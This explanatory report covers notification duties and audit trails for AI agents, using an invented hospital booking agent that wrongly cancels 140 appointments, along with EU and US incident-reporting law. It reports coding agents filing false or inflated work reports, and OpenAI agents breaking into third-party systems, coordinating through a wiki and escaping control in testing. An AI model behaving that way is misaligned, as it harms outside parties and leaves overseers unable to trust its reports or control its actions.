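# Notification and audit trails for AI systems: who learns of an action, and what evidence remains after an error

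## What can be known after an AI system acts

A notification is a message sent to an affected party or an authority to report an automated system's action or error. An audit trail is a set of records that others can later use to check what the system did and who authorised it. Both are older than artificial intelligence, but they matter more as AI agents spread. These agents are AI models connected to software tools that let them take a series of actions towards a goal. An agent can send a letter, alter a record or cancel a booking with nobody watching, so people depend on a notification or a record to learn of the action.

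Notifying people of an AI system's action and keeping evidence of it are separate tasks, and doing one well does not guarantee the other. If a system cancels a patient's appointment, the hospital may tell her promptly but be unable to explain why it was cancelled. Or it may have a complete record of the cancellation that no one opens until she arrives.

### A booking agent and the people around it

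A hypothetical example illustrates both questions. A hospital uses an AI agent to manage its outpatient bookings. The agent handles 2,000 tasks a day and makes about 12 model calls for each, or about 24,000 calls a day. One night it processes a notice that a clinic will close for one day the following week. Staff have already moved the patients booked for that day. The agent misreads the notice as a week-long closure and cancels 140 appointments on days when the clinic is open.

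The hospital and its error are invented, but AI agents do this job in practice. *Health systems scale AI agents*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that AI agents cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments in the call centre of Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital group based in Salt Lake City.

The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and is responsible for its daily operation. A software vendor built the booking agent on a language model that another company trained and runs on its own computers. Both companies are developers in the general sense; EU law calls the builder of a system its provider. The 140 patients are affected parties, people whose interests an action affects whether or not they use the system. None of them asked the agent for anything. A manager in the bookings office supervises the agent and is one of its overseers, a term that also includes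 security staff, auditors and the hospital's regulator.

### The next morning

If the hospital has made no special arrangements, most of the 140 patients see nothing. One who opens the hospital's app finds her appointment missing and cannot tell whether it was cancelled, lost to a technical fault, or removed by her own mistake. The others will find out when they arrive. Owen, in *GP practice apologises after computer glitch sends patients phantom appointments*, describes the reverse case, in which a practice in south Wales texted patients about appointments that did not exist. One of them learned the truth only at the desk. The system had been turning doctors' private reminders into messages to patients, which nobody could have guessed from the messages. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, expect a similar problem with agents that work across several systems, where a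 customer may know that a record moved but not that an agent moved it.

The manager's screen shows that the agent completed its task, processing a clinic closure and cancelling 140 appointments, perhaps with a confirmation the agent wrote itself. All of this is accurate except for the closure itself. Agents' accounts of their own work are often less accurate than that. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports by programming agents against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. They also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated the success of the task. Programming differs too much from outpatient booking for the rate to carry over, but the manager's summary has the same weakness because it comes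 from the system that made the mistake.

The vendor's monitoring shows a healthy service, because the model answered every call, the booking system accepted every cancellation, and no error code appeared. Agents are also poor at catching failures that produce no error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) planted faults in the tools of agents built on six models, over 1,920 trials. The agents treated the failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Even the lower figure overstates their ability to detect failures, since they reported nonexistent problems at a rate of 26.8%. The booking agent has less evidence of a failure than the agents in these trials, because the notice was correct and all its tools worked.

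The model developer has received thousands of requests from the vendor's account, including the one that led to the error. It has no reason to look at that request and cannot know that the clinic is open. The regulator will not learn of the error until somebody complains.

### Records and messages

A log is a time-ordered record of events, written as they happen. An entry might give the time, an appointment number, the word "cancelled" and a success code. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, an introduction to a common open-source toolkit for monitoring software, says that log entries need not belong to any particular request and usually lack context, such as where in the program the call came from. The hospital's log contains the 140 cancellations among thousands of other lines, and its entries for wrongful cancellations look the same as those for proper ones.

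A trace links the log entries that belong to one task, from the request to the final action. OpenTelemetry builds traces from spans, each of which records a single operation and is nested under the operation that called it. The booking agent's trace would start when the notice arrived and include the model calls and each tool call (a request by an agent to another program, here the booking system), through to the last cancellation. From the trace, the manager could see immediately that all 140 cancellations had one origin, but not necessarily what the notice had said.

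For that she needs a provenance record, which shows the inputs, model, agent and person behind an output or action. The World Wide Web Consortium has a standard for such records, and *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013) defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing. Here the record would include the notice as the agent received it, the time of retrieval, the model version, and the person who had permitted the agent to cancel. According to Infosecurity Magazine, investigators without provenance can reconstruct what an agent did but cannot reliably establish what influenced it.

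An audit trail consists of logs and provenance records, kept so that someone else can check them later. The *audit trail* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, requires a record sufficient to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events from inception to result, which a large volume of logs may not provide. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds that the trail must link technical records with approvals and waivers. In the booking case, it would have to show who allowed the agent to cancel appointments without a human signature, when, and within what limits. The paper also describes a hypothetical hospital where an assistant that drafts visit notes may have contributed to delays in follow-up care. To find out which version and settings were in use, the hospital's safety team has to search vendor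 documents, the configuration of the patient record system, experiment-tracking tools and email threads.

Logs, traces and provenance records have to be consulted, whereas alerts and notifications are sent to people. Overseers receive alerts so that they can look at an event, such as an unusual number of cancellations at one clinic in one night. An alert may be a false alarm, and it is useful only to somebody who can investigate or stop the agent. Patients or authorities receive notifications that something has happened. If only the clinic's manager is alerted, the patients still don't know about the cancellations.

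Engineers have written much more about the records that help them find faults than about what a patient would need. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public sources on agents, mostly research papers, with some technical documentation and governance frameworks. Of these, 37 clearly described records of the agent's activity, and one clearly described a way for a person to challenge an action. They chose the sources by hand, one researcher did most of the coding, and a system may have controls that its makers never describe, so the count measures what builders publish and is weak evidence of what they have built. The result does fit their broader argument that logs provide evidence for an accountability process but cannot replace it. A developer needs the full trace, while a patient needs to know what happened to her appointment, on whose authority, and whom to call.

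### Where knowledge is lost

Between the agent's action and the person who needs to know of it, knowledge can be lost at six points:

1. Nothing records the event.
2. The record is wrong.
3. Nobody reads the record.
4. The reader does not pass it on.
5. The message does not reach the affected party.
6. The record is gone before anyone asks for it.

Missing records are more common than organisations suppose. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), Brandy Wityak, who investigates security incidents for LevelBlue, says clients have taken three days to discover that they could not find their logs or had never stored them. Some had not been logging events they believed they were logging. The booking system might likewise record that an appointment was removed but not which account removed it. A gap like that goes unnoticed until someone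 needs the missing entry, and by then it is too late to record it.

A wrong record can stop someone from investigating an error. If the entry for each cancellation wrongly gives the reason as "clinic closed", a clerk who looks into one patient's complaint finds an explanation and stops there, whereas an empty field might have made her ask why the appointment was cancelled.

Records can go unread without a software fault. At Canterbury Hospital in Sydney, more than 3,000 emails piled up in an inbox that nobody checked, according to Infobae's *El correo que nadie abrió* (2026). They included referrals for 16 patients awaiting surgery, four of whom should have had it within 30 days and the other 12 within 90. None received an admission date. The referrals had reached the inbox their senders intended, and alerts sent there by an AI agent would have gone unread too.

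Sometimes a person reads the record but doesn't pass on what they learn. Suppose the manager spots the 140 cancellations at nine o'clock, reverses them and tells no one. The vendor's other hospital customers then keep running the same agent with the same weakness. Delay in reporting can do similar harm. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that OpenAI let a further 30 days pass after it discovered that its agent had broken into an Australian Medicare statistics portal.

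Messages also fail in delivery. Yle's *Yli 4000 potilasta ei saanut ajoissa tietoa heille varatusta ajasta* reports that about 4,200 patients of the Helsinki hospital group HUS did not hear of their appointments in time because a contractor had left letters unsent since May or June. Some of the appointments had already passed when HUS found out. Its staff phoned the patients due the next day first, then those due the following week. A hospital that counts patients as informed once it hands their letters to a contractor cannot tell when letters go unsent.

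Organisations keep each record for a set retention period, starting when it is created, and then delete it. Wityak finds that firewall records of connections to outside AI services are likely to be deleted first, often before investigators arrive. If the booking vendor keeps the text of model calls for 30 days and a patient complains in the sixth week, the hospital can still prove that the agent cancelled her appointment, but not what the agent had read.

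One failure can involve several of these losses. Mellor's *Robot programme caused deletion of 1,800 patients from NHS waiting list* describes a London hospital trust where an automated process dropped patients from a waiting list after 180 days if the trust had no capacity to see them. The trust did not know, and nobody told the patients' family doctors. The person who monitored the software had moved to another job and had not been replaced. More than 200 patients had been dropped in the same way in April 2019. The trust had responded by adding a second automated process, overseen by one person, to put deleted patients back on the list.

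### Why agents are harder to follow than ordinary software

The London software was predictable. One member of staff told the trust's working group that robots only do what they are programmed to do, and anyone who looked could have found the 180-day rule. An engineer can usually find out why an ordinary program cancelled a booking by reading the code and then running it again on the same input, but neither step is reliable with an AI agent.

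Running an AI system again may give a different result. A language model computes scores for the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), turns the scores into probabilities and may then pick a token by chance. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial for managers and researchers, traces how that choice can lead to a different search, tool call or decision to stop. To measure this variation, Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, ten times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same input, so any variation had to come from the models.

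He compared the runs in two ways. One score, from 0 to 1, reflects how closely the runs agree on which tools to use and in what order. It averaged 0.87. The other reflects how far they agree on the arguments, the details that the agent fills in when it calls a tool. For two calls with sets of details A and B, it is the number of details they share divided by the number of distinct details in both together:

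|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This averaged 0.69. In the scheduling tasks, the nearest to the hospital's, the two scores were 0.91 and 0.77.

The gap between the two scores matters for the booking agent. Suppose that one run asks the booking system for all appointments at the eye clinic from Monday to Monday, and another asks for those from Monday to Friday. Both runs use the same tools in the same order, so the first score is 1. The calls share two of four distinct details (the clinic and the start date), so the second score is 0.5. Yagubyan found that differences in arguments did not predict failure in his tasks, where many were as trivial as "Alice" against "alice". In the hospital's case, however, the error lies entirely in the end date. The models he tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind today's, so his figures are a poor guide to current rates. But as long as models pick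 by chance, a hospital that repeats the task the next morning may see the agent handle the notice correctly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that auditors also find it harder to check compliance when the sequence of actions varies from run to run.

Reading the code does not help much either, because no line of it changes one day to a week. The action depended partly on the text the model was given: the wording of the notice, the hospital's standing instructions, and any earlier messages still in view. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, cites differences in this surrounding text, along with chance and changing conditions, to explain why prompts that look identical can lead to different actions. If someone in the estates office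 rewords the notice at eight in the morning, the version that misled the agent is lost unless a copy was saved.

The evidence is also spread across several organizations. The hospital has the notice in its files, the vendor has the agent's instructions and traces, and the model calls passed through the model developer's computers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents may start other agents, in chains of delegation that operators cannot always see, and that the tools that carry out an action may lie outside the system's monitoring.

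Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that harm in such systems can come from a combination of parts that each passed their own review, when no single party designed the combination. Without a record of the whole sequence, they argue, each party blames another. They would measure a party's contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if that party's decisions were removed and everything else stayed the same. They accept that nobody can observe this quantity directly and that investigators would have to approximate it from traces, permissions and controlled reruns. They go too far in calling such provenance the only viable basis for responsibility, since the hospital's contract with its vendor could settle who pays for the 140 appointments without it. However, neither the hospital nor the vendor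 could use the contract to work out whether to change the notice, the instructions or the model.

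## Deciding who must be told, and how soon

When the manager finds 140 cancellations at a clinic that is open, she has to decide whom to tell before anybody knows what went wrong. The hospital can make most of that decision in advance by listing the kinds of action the agent takes, the errors it could make, and the people and organisations each one affects. For each action or error and each party it affects, the hospital sets which event triggers a message, who must send it, and by when.

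### A table for the booking agent

| Action or error | Who is told | Trigger | Deadline | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cancellation | Patient | The booking system accepts the change | Same day | Bookings manager |
| Wrong cancellation | Patient | Staff have reason to doubt the cancellation | 4 hours | Bookings manager |
| Wrong cancellation | Clinic | Staff have reason to doubt the cancellation | 1 hour | Bookings manager |
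| Several wrong cancellations with one origin | Vendor | Staff find the second one | Same day | Head of IT |
| Delay that may have harmed a patient | Patient and health regulator | A clinician suspects a link | 24 hours | Medical director |
| Message that shows one patient's details to another | Data protection authority, and the patient if the risk to her is high | Staff discover the message | 72 hours for the authority, sooner for the patient | Data protection officer |

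The hospital in this invented example chose the deadlines itself, apart from the 72 hours, which comes from EU data protection law.

Most of the triggers are suspicions. If the hospital waited until it knew the cause, patients would hear nothing until the vendor's engineers had finished investigating, but at first patients only need to know whether to come in.

A deadline should be based on the last moment when the recipient can still do something useful. Four hours is reasonable for the wrongly cancelled appointments, even though they are days away, because the clinic could give the empty slots to other people that morning. Staff must also be able to meet the deadline. At five minutes each, 140 calls would take one clerk nearly 12 hours and three clerks just under four, so promising four hours commits the hospital to finding three clerks.

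The last column should name a post and a deputy, so the duty does not lapse when somebody changes jobs, as the monitoring did at the London trust. Some pairs need no message. For example, a regulator has no use for a report of every correct cancellation. The hospital should write "nobody" against those pairs, so later readers know the omission was deliberate.

### Three duties that are easily confused

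A hospital that uses AI to manage its bookings has three separate legal duties: to tell patients that it uses the system, to tell a particular patient that her appointment has been cancelled, and to tell her if the cancellation was a mistake. These duties have different recipients and deadlines, and an organisation can comply fully with one while ignoring the other two. A notice on the hospital's website, for example, informs patients only that the system is in use.

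The EU's AI Act contains all three, but some of its provisions do not apply yet. Many cover only "high-risk" systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the obligations on those systems. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products as safety components. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the change, the amending act took effect on 27 July 2026 and withdrew nothing that was already in force.

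**Telling people that AI is in use.** Article 50 covers systems at every level of risk and has applied since 2 August 2026. The provider of a system that talks to people must make sure they know it is an AI, unless the context makes that obvious. Deployers have separate duties for deepfakes, emotion recognition and some published text. The Commission finished its guidelines on the article on 20 July. National Law Review's *Final Guidelines on Transparency Obligations under Article 50* reports that people must have the information by the first interaction at the latest, and that a line buried in the terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough. The requirement to mark output in a machine-readable form had a grace period until 2 December 2026 for generative systems already on the market.

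Article 50 of the EU AI Act entitles a patient who phones the hospital and speaks to the agent to know that she is speaking to an AI, but it does not cover a patient whose appointment the agent cancels without interacting with her. Article 26 comes closer to covering that patient, because it requires deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to inform people when such a system makes decisions about them or helps to make them. It also requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Both Article 26 duties have been postponed to December 2027.

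They probably would not cover a booking agent even then. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists certain systems that control access to essential services as high-risk, and Annex III includes those that judge eligibility for public healthcare or sort emergency patients by urgency. An agent that moves appointments when a clinic closes does neither. If the vendor added a feature that chose which patients got the scarce early slots, the hospital would have to reconsider the question.

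Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not require an organisation to announce a decision, but Articles 13 to 15 require it to disclose that it makes such decisions and to give meaningful information about the logic involved, both when it collects the data and when the person asks.

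Article 86 of the AI Act will add a right to an explanation of an individual decision. It will apply where a deployer relies on a high-risk system from Annex III and the person considers that the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article sets no deadline. The person also has to ask for the explanation, so somebody who does not know that an automated system was involved is unlikely to use the right.

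In the United States, the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an additional notice when the refusal is based on a credit report. These duties are the same whether a clerk or an AI model makes the decision.

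State rules on automated decisions use elements of both approaches. From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require businesses to give notice before they use automated technology in place of a human to make significant decisions about matters such as credit, housing, employment or healthcare. Consumers will be able to ask how the technology reached a decision and, with exceptions, to opt out. The regulations cover only businesses subject to the state's consumer privacy law, so they don't apply to a public hospital. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires notice that an automated system is in use and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, a plain explanation of the system's role.

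### Reports that something went wrong

Article 73 of the AI Act obliges the provider of a high-risk system to report a "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) sets out the definition. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

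- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of the provider, or where applicable the deployer, becoming aware of the incident. After a death, the limit is 10 days, and a suspected causal link is enough to require a report. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A company that fails to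 report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers almost nothing yet because it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the obligations on those systems do not begin until December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system put on the market before then comes under the requirements only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Under the Omnibus, a company that builds both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it now reports to the Commission's AI Office. The booking vendor uses another company's model, so it would report to a national authority.

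The guidance on Article 73 is not final either. The consultation on the draft, announced in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), closed on 7 November 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. The draft interprets the duty broadly. Latham & Watkins report that a wrong medical analysis would count even if the harm came only after a doctor had acted on it. On that reading, a high-risk booking system could cause a reportable incident by delaying a cancer patient's scan. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes one system and one cause. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that pushed prices up by reacting to each other, without explicit coordination. In such a case, each provider could truthfully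 report that its own system had worked as designed, or not report at all.

Makers of the largest models have a separate duty, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists as two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

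The GDPR's rules on data breaches apply to every organisation that handles personal data, whether or not it uses AI. Under Article 33, the organisation responsible for the data must notify its data protection authority without undue delay, and where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. A contractor that processes the data must tell the organisation that hired it. Article 34 requires the organisation to tell the people concerned without undue delay when the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches.

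Of these provisions, only Article 34 could oblige the hospital to tell its 140 patients of the error, and that depends on whether the error counts as a personal data breach. Such a breach is a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, among other things. The agent's mistaken changes to the records seem to fit this definition, but a lawyer could argue that no security measure failed, because the agent used access that the hospital had given it. A cautious hospital would treat the error as a breach and start counting the 72 hours. Health law may require the hospital to tell patients sooner. In England, for instance, a statutory duty of candour requires providers to tell patients about safety incidents that cause harm above a set level.

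The American duties are aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or disclose it within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the qualifying events:

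- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round safety controls

Developers with revenue above $500 million can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred.

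These duties are recent. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). None of the American duties would apply to the booking error, because the vendor did not train the model and the error caused no death, injury or catastrophe for the model's developer to report.

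### An outsider with no contract

The rules are weakest when an agent harms someone who is neither its user nor a customer of its maker. In 2026 this happened to DseWiki, a dormant German site where software developers had once shared notes. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* gives the findings of four security researchers. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's systems used the site as a message board to store results and leave hints for later agents. The researchers counted 14,666 changes to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to exploit the site's security flaws. If no personal data was exposed, whom did OpenAI have to tell?

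The first two kinds of notice do not apply, because the agents were not there to converse with the site's users and made no decision about any person. The GDPR's breach rules do not apply because no personal data was involved. Article 73 would not apply even if it were fully in force, since these were not high-risk systems in the legal sense. The incident also fell short of the harm thresholds in California's SB 53, since nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The state might have argued that the agents were deceiving their developer to escape its controls, but that part of SB 53, as enacted, also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

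That leaves Article 55. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, compares the episode with each part of the definition and concludes, probably correctly, that none clearly fits, since no one died, critical infrastructure kept running, and agent chatter on a dormant wiki falls far short of serious harm to property. He adds that the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, requires companies to consider "near misses" when they reassess their own safety measures, a category the Act itself does not contain. The wiki episode would have counted as a near miss, but only for OpenAI's internal reassessment.

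It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the episode anyway. When journalists asked about the wiki on 7 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI, and both EFE and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) took him to mean a report on the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that the company had reported its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but not the wiki incident. The spokesman does not name the incident in the words EFE quotes, which may explain the disagreement. The Commission also confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a further case, in which its agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems.

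The Hugging Face attack was much more serious, but EU and California law treated it differently. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the AI Act required a report, but warn that it may not require one for future incidents. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California took the position that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

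That helps to explain the claims California chose when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two, one under the state's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. Neither, as reported, alleges that the company missed an SB 53 deadline. Disclosure is part of the argument about harm. The complaint, quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), alleges that the extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". The Attorney General's office adds, in the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), that the company has not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI replies that it has published technical and independent reports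 and has cooperated with the office. No court has ruled. The complaint also cites OpenAI's own admission to the office that agents had escaped its control on more than 80 occasions in testing, a figure that is relevant to the reporting rules whoever wins.

OpenAI itself wants SB 53 amended. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. That would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it might not cover the wiki, where anyone could edit the pages.

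Even where a report is compulsory, it goes to the wrong place from the outsider's point of view. The recipient is a market surveillance authority, the AI Office or the Office of Emergency Services. Of the incident rules above, only Article 34 of the GDPR sends a message to the people harmed, and it depends on personal data. In the wiki case, these rules required nobody to tell:

- the owner of the site
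- the developers whose notes were on it
- the operators of other open sites that the agents might use next
- other AI companies, whose agents might find the same message board

Company policy fills some of this gap. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure for disclosing cases in which its models act against their instructions or goals. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI has six business days to publish a case that is ready, 12 for one that needs a minor investigation, and no fixed limit for a complex one. Complex cases include those that may require notifying a third party. OpenAI can contact a site's owner before it publishes anything, but the framework sets no deadline for doing so.

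An organisation that wants to do better can add a row to its own table for people with whom it has no relationship. Any unauthorised change to somebody else's system, whether or not it did damage, would trigger a message to that system's owner.

### Reporting early or waiting for the facts

The argument for reporting early is that the recipient may be able to prevent harm, and that a sender who is allowed to wait will find reasons to. OpenAI's record in 2026 supports the second point. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that it had "often waited until we could collate several instances into one report". OpenAI also knew about the wiki and chose not to disclose it. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports its explanation that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before. Each of those reasons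 is defensible by itself, but as a result outsiders published the wiki and RubyGems stories first.

The argument for waiting is that early facts are often wrong. The researchers who exposed the RubyGems case alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, and OpenAI has been unable to confirm it. A report on the first day would have had to present the allegation as established or leave out the most alarming part. False alarms also burden whoever receives them, and an authority that receives hundreds of thin reports may miss the one that matters. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, lists how to triage incident information among the choices California has to make at the start. A company may also fear that a report will look like a confession, which is why the code of practice states that reporting "is not an admission of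 wrongdoing".

How strong each argument is depends on who receives the message. Let *p* be the probability that the error is real, *H* the harm that an early message would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of a message that turns out to be needless. Telling people early is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H)

If the hospital judges a missed appointment to be 20 times as bad as an unnecessary phone call, it should ring a patient as soon as the chance of a wrong cancellation is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Once the manager has seen that the clinic is open, the chance is far higher than that. For a press release, *C* might be larger than *H*, because a release is hard to take back and prevents little harm that the phone calls haven't already prevented. If *C* is three times *H*, the hospital should wait until it is 75% sure. The inequality leaves out the sender's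 own interest in silence, so the organisation should set these thresholds before an incident gives anyone a reason to hide something.

Staged reports meet both arguments. The sender quickly reports only what it knows, marks what is still unknown, and sends the rest as the investigation proceeds. Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report followed by a complete one, and Article 33 of the GDPR allows information in phases. The timetable for general-purpose models is more detailed. After the initial report, act legal explains, the provider sends an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS 2, is faster at the start, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that.

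For the booking error, the hospital could message patients by ten in the morning to say that it may have cancelled their appointments by mistake, ask them to keep the time free, and tell them that someone will ring that day. The call confirms the appointment or offers another. The hospital sends an explanation when it has one, perhaps weeks later. The first message to the vendor should give the time, the clinic and the number of cancellations, so that the vendor can check its other customers before it knows why the agent misread the notice.

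Staging works only if everyone who received the first report also receives the later ones. A patient who hears that her appointment "may" be cancelled and then hears nothing is worse off than one who gets a single late but definite call. Staging also leaves open when the time starts to run. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company that investigates slowly gets a later deadline. The GDPR and Article 73 count from awareness, which is harder to delay, though an organisation can still argue about exactly when it became aware. The hospital can avoid that argument in its own table by counting from a timestamped event, such as the first complaint or the first time a staff member opened the list of cancellations.

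## Choosing what to record

The explanation that the hospital owes its patients, perhaps weeks after the error, depends on what its systems recorded on the night. Nobody can go back and record more, so the hospital and its vendor have to choose the fields before anything goes wrong. The easiest way is to start from the questions an investigator will ask. Five of them come up after almost any error:

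| Question | Fields that answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Every tool call with its arguments, in order, with times |
| What had it been shown? | The exact text sent to the model for each call |
| Which version ran? | Versions of the model, its settings, the standing instructions and the tools |
| What was it allowed to do? | The permission in force, any approval, and who gave it |
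| What changed in the world? | The values in the affected records before and after |

An ordinary software log records a program's actions and sometimes the changes they made. It rarely records what the program was shown, because most programs don't act on the wording of a notice.

### One cancelled appointment

Suppose, in the invented example, that the notice reads "Week beginning 15 June. Eye clinic closed Monday for floor repairs." Among the 140 appointments that the agent cancels is one on Thursday 18 June. A full trace would hold these entries for it:

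1. The request. At 02:14 on 10 June the hospital's document system passes the notice to the agent. The entry opens a task number that every later entry repeats.
2. The text sent to the model, character for character: the standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools, the notice, and any earlier messages.
3. The model and its settings. These include the exact version (a product name can cover several), the temperature, which controls how far chance affects the choice of words, and the limit on the length of the answer.
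4. The model's output, with any reasoning it wrote and the tool call it asked for.
5. The tool calls with their arguments. One asks for all eye clinic appointments from 15 to 19 June. A later one cancels appointment 80213 and gives the reason as "clinic closed".
6. The tool results. The booking system returns 140 appointments, none of them on the Monday, and later confirms the cancellation.
7. The approval. Nobody approved this cancellation individually, so the entry points to the standing permission that the bookings manager signed in March.
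8. The database change. Appointment 80213 goes from "booked" to "cancelled" at 02:16, with the old values and the account that made the change.

None of these entries looks wrong by itself. The error appears only when an investigator compares the notice with the search and sees that the clinic closes on Monday but the search runs to Friday. The tool result also shows 140 patients on four days and none on the fifth, so someone probably cleared the fifth day by hand.

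The approval and database change entries are easy to leave out. If the approval field is empty, a reader cannot tell whether nobody approved the cancellation or nobody recorded the approval. The tool result shows only that the booking system reported success, so it cannot replace the database change entry, though the two can seem to duplicate each other. Staff also need the old values in that entry to restore the appointment.

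### The text as the model received it

A copy of what the agent read is useful even though the hospital still has the notice in its files, because the agent may have read something different. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the software around it, known as scaffolding, assembles the whole text each time. The model can accept only a limited amount, so when a task runs long, the scaffolding may drop the oldest messages, cut a document short, or replace part of the history with a summary.

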